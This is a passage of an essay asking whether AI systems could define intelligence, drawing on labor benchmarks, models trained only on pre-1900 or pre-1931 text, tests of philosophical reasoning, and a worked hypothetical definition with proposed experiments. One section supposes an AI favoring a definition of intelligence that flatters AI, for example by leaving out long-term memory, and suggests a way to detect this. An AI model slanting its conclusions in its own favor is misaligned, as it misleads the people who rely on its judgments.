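The second half of the prediction has held up less well. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. Human judges have to agree only on whether each result is at least as good as the one the professional delivered, not on what makes a good design in general. The best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects in 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2, working at high effort, passed on 41.3%.

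Mastroianni could reply that the client had already defined the problem. That is partly true, because a brief describes what the client wants and someone has already produced an acceptable answer. But human freelancers need a brief too, and the claim that AI needs someone to say what they want is much weaker than the claim that AI is hopeless.

In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Breen (2026) describes trying GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on unsolved historical problems. Breen expects historians who work with such models to make many advances, which was not the case a year earlier. The models do best when experts have already picked out the problem, the evidence is online and, most importantly, someone can clearly prove or disprove the answer. Defining intelligence meets the first two conditions fairly well but not the third.

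### Models that have read only old texts

Nobody can run Mastroianni's Greek experiment exactly, because far too little ancient Greek writing survives to train a modern language model. It would also be a slightly different test from the one he describes, because the philosopher Anaxagoras had already taught in the fifth century BC that the moon was made of earth. An AI that had read everything would have had to pick out the right opinion rather than invent it.

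In February 2026 Hassabis suggested training a model only on what people knew by 1911 and testing whether it could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, built a model called Machina Mirabilis from text written before 1900. Hla gave it descriptions of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and of an elevator thought experiment that had helped Einstein. According to 张, the model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It usually failed and only imitated the language of old physics books.

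*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on English text from before 1931. Levine and colleagues tested whether it could learn to program in Python, which appeared sixty years later, by giving it a few sample programs and 100 tries at each problem. It did far worse than a similar model trained on the web. All its correct programs were a single line or a small change to one of the samples. In one case it was given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some grasp of inverse operations, though it is a very small step.

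A model trained on Classical Chinese gave the answers closest to "the moon is a god." *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports that the model explained the internet in the language of Qing dynasty officials discussing manufacturing quotas, and artificial intelligence in terms of Buddhist wisdom and karma. Its grammar was perfect, but the content was entirely wrong. A Qing official who had never heard of the internet wouldn't have done any better, so this tests whether a model admits ignorance more than whether it can discover anything.

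These failures are weak evidence about today's leading models, because the old-text models are much less capable. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that even the largest of them recall only a modest share of the historical events they should know about. One matches GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, on a set of school science questions. Poor transcription is part of the reason. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. They think they could collect enough old text for a model about as good as the original ChatGPT, which is still far less capable than Claude Fable 5.2.

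A success would be hard to interpret too, because later knowledge gets into the training data through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. The supposedly pre-1931 model contains information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The leaks seem to be small, since *A Language Model from 1913* found knowledge of at most 0.9% of later events in such models, even with lenient marking. But a single later physics textbook in the training data could invalidate a test about relativity.

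A version of this test could also be applied to intelligence. Researchers could train a model on text from before 1904, give it Spearman's correlations between the schoolboys' results in different subjects, and see whether it proposed a common factor to explain them. A really impressive model would also propose Thomson's alternative explanation, that the correlations come from many overlapping abilities.

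### Recognizing a new idea and having one

Instead of keeping later knowledge out of a model, researchers can disguise the problem. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to say which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation, in the way that Einstein reinterpreted equations that Lorentz had explained by an invisible medium called the aether. The model saw three episodes from the history of science and two invented ones, 12 times each. In one condition everything kept its usual name, and in another the researchers replaced the names with meaningless ones:

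| Episode | With names | Without names |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity or the aether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Dark energy or dust in space | 67% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% |
| All five | 87% | 48% |

Guessing would give 50%, so without the names the model showed no overall ability to recognize a reinterpretation. The exception was relativity, whose formula is easy to recognize whatever letters it uses. The names themselves must have contained useful hints, because the model also did well on the invented episodes when they had names, and it can't have read about those. Remembering the history therefore can't fully explain why the names helped. The model was also fairly small, and five episodes are not many.

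In *LLMs can't jump*, the Google DeepMind researcher Zahavy (2026) argues that the problem is deeper than memory. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out what follows from a rule, induction finds a rule in many examples, and abduction proposes a new explanation for something puzzling. Einstein had very little data that called for general relativity, so induction can't explain how he found it. He couldn't have deduced its basic assumptions either, because his deductions started from them. Zahavy grants that a language model given those assumptions could plausibly have worked out the rest, but thinks that language models have no mechanism for proposing them.

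A definition is also a starting point, so nobody can deduce it from something more basic. Unlike Einstein, someone defining intelligence has plenty of data, but the same correlations fit both a causal g and Thomson's many abilities. An AI that only summarized the data would therefore get no further than psychologists have. It would have to think of a way to tell the two theories apart.

Mullainathan's own work shows how a system can learn from data without finding the right concept. He and his colleagues gave an AI model many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. According to 张, when the researchers looked for the law of gravity in the model, they found a different, wrong law for each solar system. Similarly, an AI could become very good at predicting benchmark scores by using one rule for coding models and another for chatbots, with no single concept of intelligence behind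 them.

Zahavy's claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of the leap is too strong for this evidence. No model trained only on old text is yet anywhere near as capable as the leading systems, and those systems were trained on text about relativity. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture suggests that the leading systems can invent at least small concepts.

### How well language models do philosophy

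Philosophers often test a definition by looking for counterexamples. Suppose someone defines intelligence as how well a person achieves their goals. A rich person who buys whatever they want is a counterexample, because they succeed without being especially clever. The person who proposed the definition can then revise it, perhaps by comparing only people with the same resources, and the critic looks for a new counterexample.

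*The Counterexample Game* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models produced counterexamples to definitions and repaired the definitions in response. Even Claude Opus 4.5, the best model tested, found it hard to do either well. Five human experts judged many of the models' counterexamples invalid, and so did Opus 4.5 when it acted as a judge, so it could reject at least some bad counterexamples. A system that generated many objections and rejected most of them might therefore do better than one that gave its first idea, provided it rejected the right ones.

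Newer models are probably better at working out a definition than older ones. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) tested how well models judge philosophical arguments and found that newer and larger models usually did better than older and smaller ones from the same company. For example, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1. Improvement wasn't guaranteed, because developers train models to please users and to avoid harmful answers, and either kind of training could make a model less willing to question a widely accepted idea.

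Sounding like a philosopher is much easier than working out a definition. A review, *From Text to Discovery* (2026), describes studies in which GPT-3, now a very old model, produced passages comparable to the work of professional philosophers such as Daniel Dennett. Experts could tell the difference more often than chance, but less often than the researchers had expected. A well-written argument is therefore not a good enough reason to accept an AI's definition of intelligence.

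### Why a definition is harder than a proof

When developers train a model on mathematics, a program can mark millions of attempts as right or wrong. Nobody can mark definitions of intelligence this way, because there is no answer key. Developers could ask people or other models to grade the definitions, but the model would then learn to write definitions that graders like.

Levine and colleagues ran into a mild case of this when they tried to train their pre-1931 model to follow instructions without picking up modern habits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the model's answers, and the average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. But after similar training, a smaller version of the model wrote in listicles, the numbered lists common on modern websites. If graders can change a model's style without meaning to, they could also push its definition of intelligence toward their own, so graders who believe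 in g would probably produce a model that defends g very well.

Another problem is that a language model has seen the famous definitions many times, along with the standard arguments for each, so it can write a competent blend of them without having found anything out. Asking several models and looking for agreement doesn't help much. Levine and colleagues point out that modern language models are all closely related, because they learned from the web directly or from the output of other models that did. Ten models could therefore agree on a definition simply because they learned from the same sources.

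A blend can still be useful. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) doubts that more effort will ever produce a universal definition and instead describes intelligence by a list of features. These include learning, planning, knowledge and efficiency, and a system can have each to a different degree. A language model could easily have written a similar list. The hard part is deciding what to leave out and what to do when the features conflict, for example when one system knows more and another learns faster.

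### Whether a system can define its own intelligence

Asking an AI to define intelligence seems circular when people disagree about whether it has any. We would have to know that the AI was intelligent before we could trust its definition, but we would need the definition to know that.

The same argument would also rule out human researchers, since Spearman and Binet studied intelligence before there was an agreed definition they could be shown to meet. They started with a rough idea of who was clever and improved on it, much as the makers of the first thermometers started from their sense of touch.

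We also don't need to know whether an author is intelligent if we can check the work. Lean's proof checker would accept a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis whether it came from Claude, a professor or random typing. The circularity objection applies only if we believe a definition because a clever system proposed it.

People have one advantage over AI systems in defining "intelligence", because the way people use the word determines its ordinary meaning. A definition that ignored this usage would describe something else. An AI can learn how people use the word from what they write, but if it disagreed with nearly everyone about whether a sorting program was intelligent, it would be wrong about the ordinary meaning.

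A more practical worry is that an AI might favor a definition that makes AI look good, perhaps by leaving out long-term memory, for which Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero. This bias could come from training on a lot of text by people who think memory is unimportant. Humans have the same problem. Terman, a professor, defined intelligence as abstract thinking, which professors tend to be good at.

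Researchers could look for this bias by asking several models with different strengths to choose between the same definitions. If models that are good at coding keep choosing definitions that reward coding, and models that are good at conversation don't, their choices should count for less.

### Judging a definition without trusting its author

There seems to be no well-documented case of an AI system producing an original definition of intelligence and defending it against experts. As a hypothetical example, an AI might propose that a system is intelligent to the extent that learning some tasks reduces the number of examples it needs to learn the next one. To measure this, a tester would train one of two identical copies of a system on other tasks, then teach both copies a new task. The score would be the number of examples needed by the copy without the earlier training, divided by the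 number needed by the other copy.

Carnap's four tests apply to this proposal no matter who wrote it. It is simple because it uses a single ratio. It is also fairly exact because a tester can count examples, which is easier than calculating the Kolmogorov complexities in Legg and Hutter's or Chollet's formula. The tester would still need a list of tasks and a rule for when a system has learned one, such as getting nine out of ten answers right.

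It does worse on similarity to the ordinary concept. Deep Blue rightly gets no credit for its chess, but consider two systems that can both learn:

| System | Examples needed without earlier training | Examples needed after earlier training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| G | 10 | 5 | 2 |

F gets five times G's score, although G learns much faster both before and after the training. Hardly anyone would call F more intelligent, so the AI would have to repair the definition or explain why people should change their minds. It could repair the definition by counting the total examples a system needs to learn a series of new tasks, where later tasks build on earlier ones, with fewer being better. If the two tasks in the table formed such a series, F would need 1,100 examples and G would need 15.

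Carnap's remaining test, fruitfulness, takes more work to apply. Although a proposal about how to use a word can't be false, the AI would presumably also claim that its definition picks out something important, which could be false. If the total number of examples didn't predict anything else, there would be little reason to call it intelligence.

The best predictions to check are ones that don't follow from rival definitions. Suppose two new models have the same average benchmark score, but one needs far fewer examples to learn a series of tasks. If intelligence is defined as the average score, they should do equally well in an unfamiliar job, but under the AI's definition, the quicker learner should do better. Now suppose two models need equally few examples, but one had a hundred times as much training before the test. They are equally intelligent under the AI's definition. Chollet would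 call the one with less training more intelligent, and might expect it to cope better with tasks unlike anything either had seen.

Researchers could find 20 pairs of new models of the first kind, record which model in each pair is more intelligent by the definition, and then give both an unfamiliar job. If the definition were useless, its predictions of which model would do better would be right for about ten pairs. They would be right for 15 or more by luck only about once in 50 tries. Models from the same developer tend to be alike, so the pairs should come from as many developers as possible.

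The models have to be new because an AI could easily fit a definition to results it had already read. The researchers should also settle the wording of the competing definitions beforehand, so that nobody can change them to suit the results, and hide who wrote each one from the judges. Mullainathan suggests judging any theory from an AI scientist by its simplicity and how much it explains, as well as by the accuracy of its predictions. Those criteria would have revealed the flaw in the model that had a different law of gravity for every solar system.

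Even if a definition passed all these tests, people could still disagree about which series of tasks to use. A series about comforting children would produce different winners from one about repairing software. An AI could show how the ranking changes with each choice, but experiments alone can't show which tasks should matter to a school or an employer.

Nguyen suggests that debates would be clearer if people had separate words for the different things they mean by intelligence, such as performance, reasoning and efficiency. An AI could propose a definition for each of these, and researchers could test each one separately. A definition of efficient learning could then succeed even if people never agreed whether intelligence is efficient learning.
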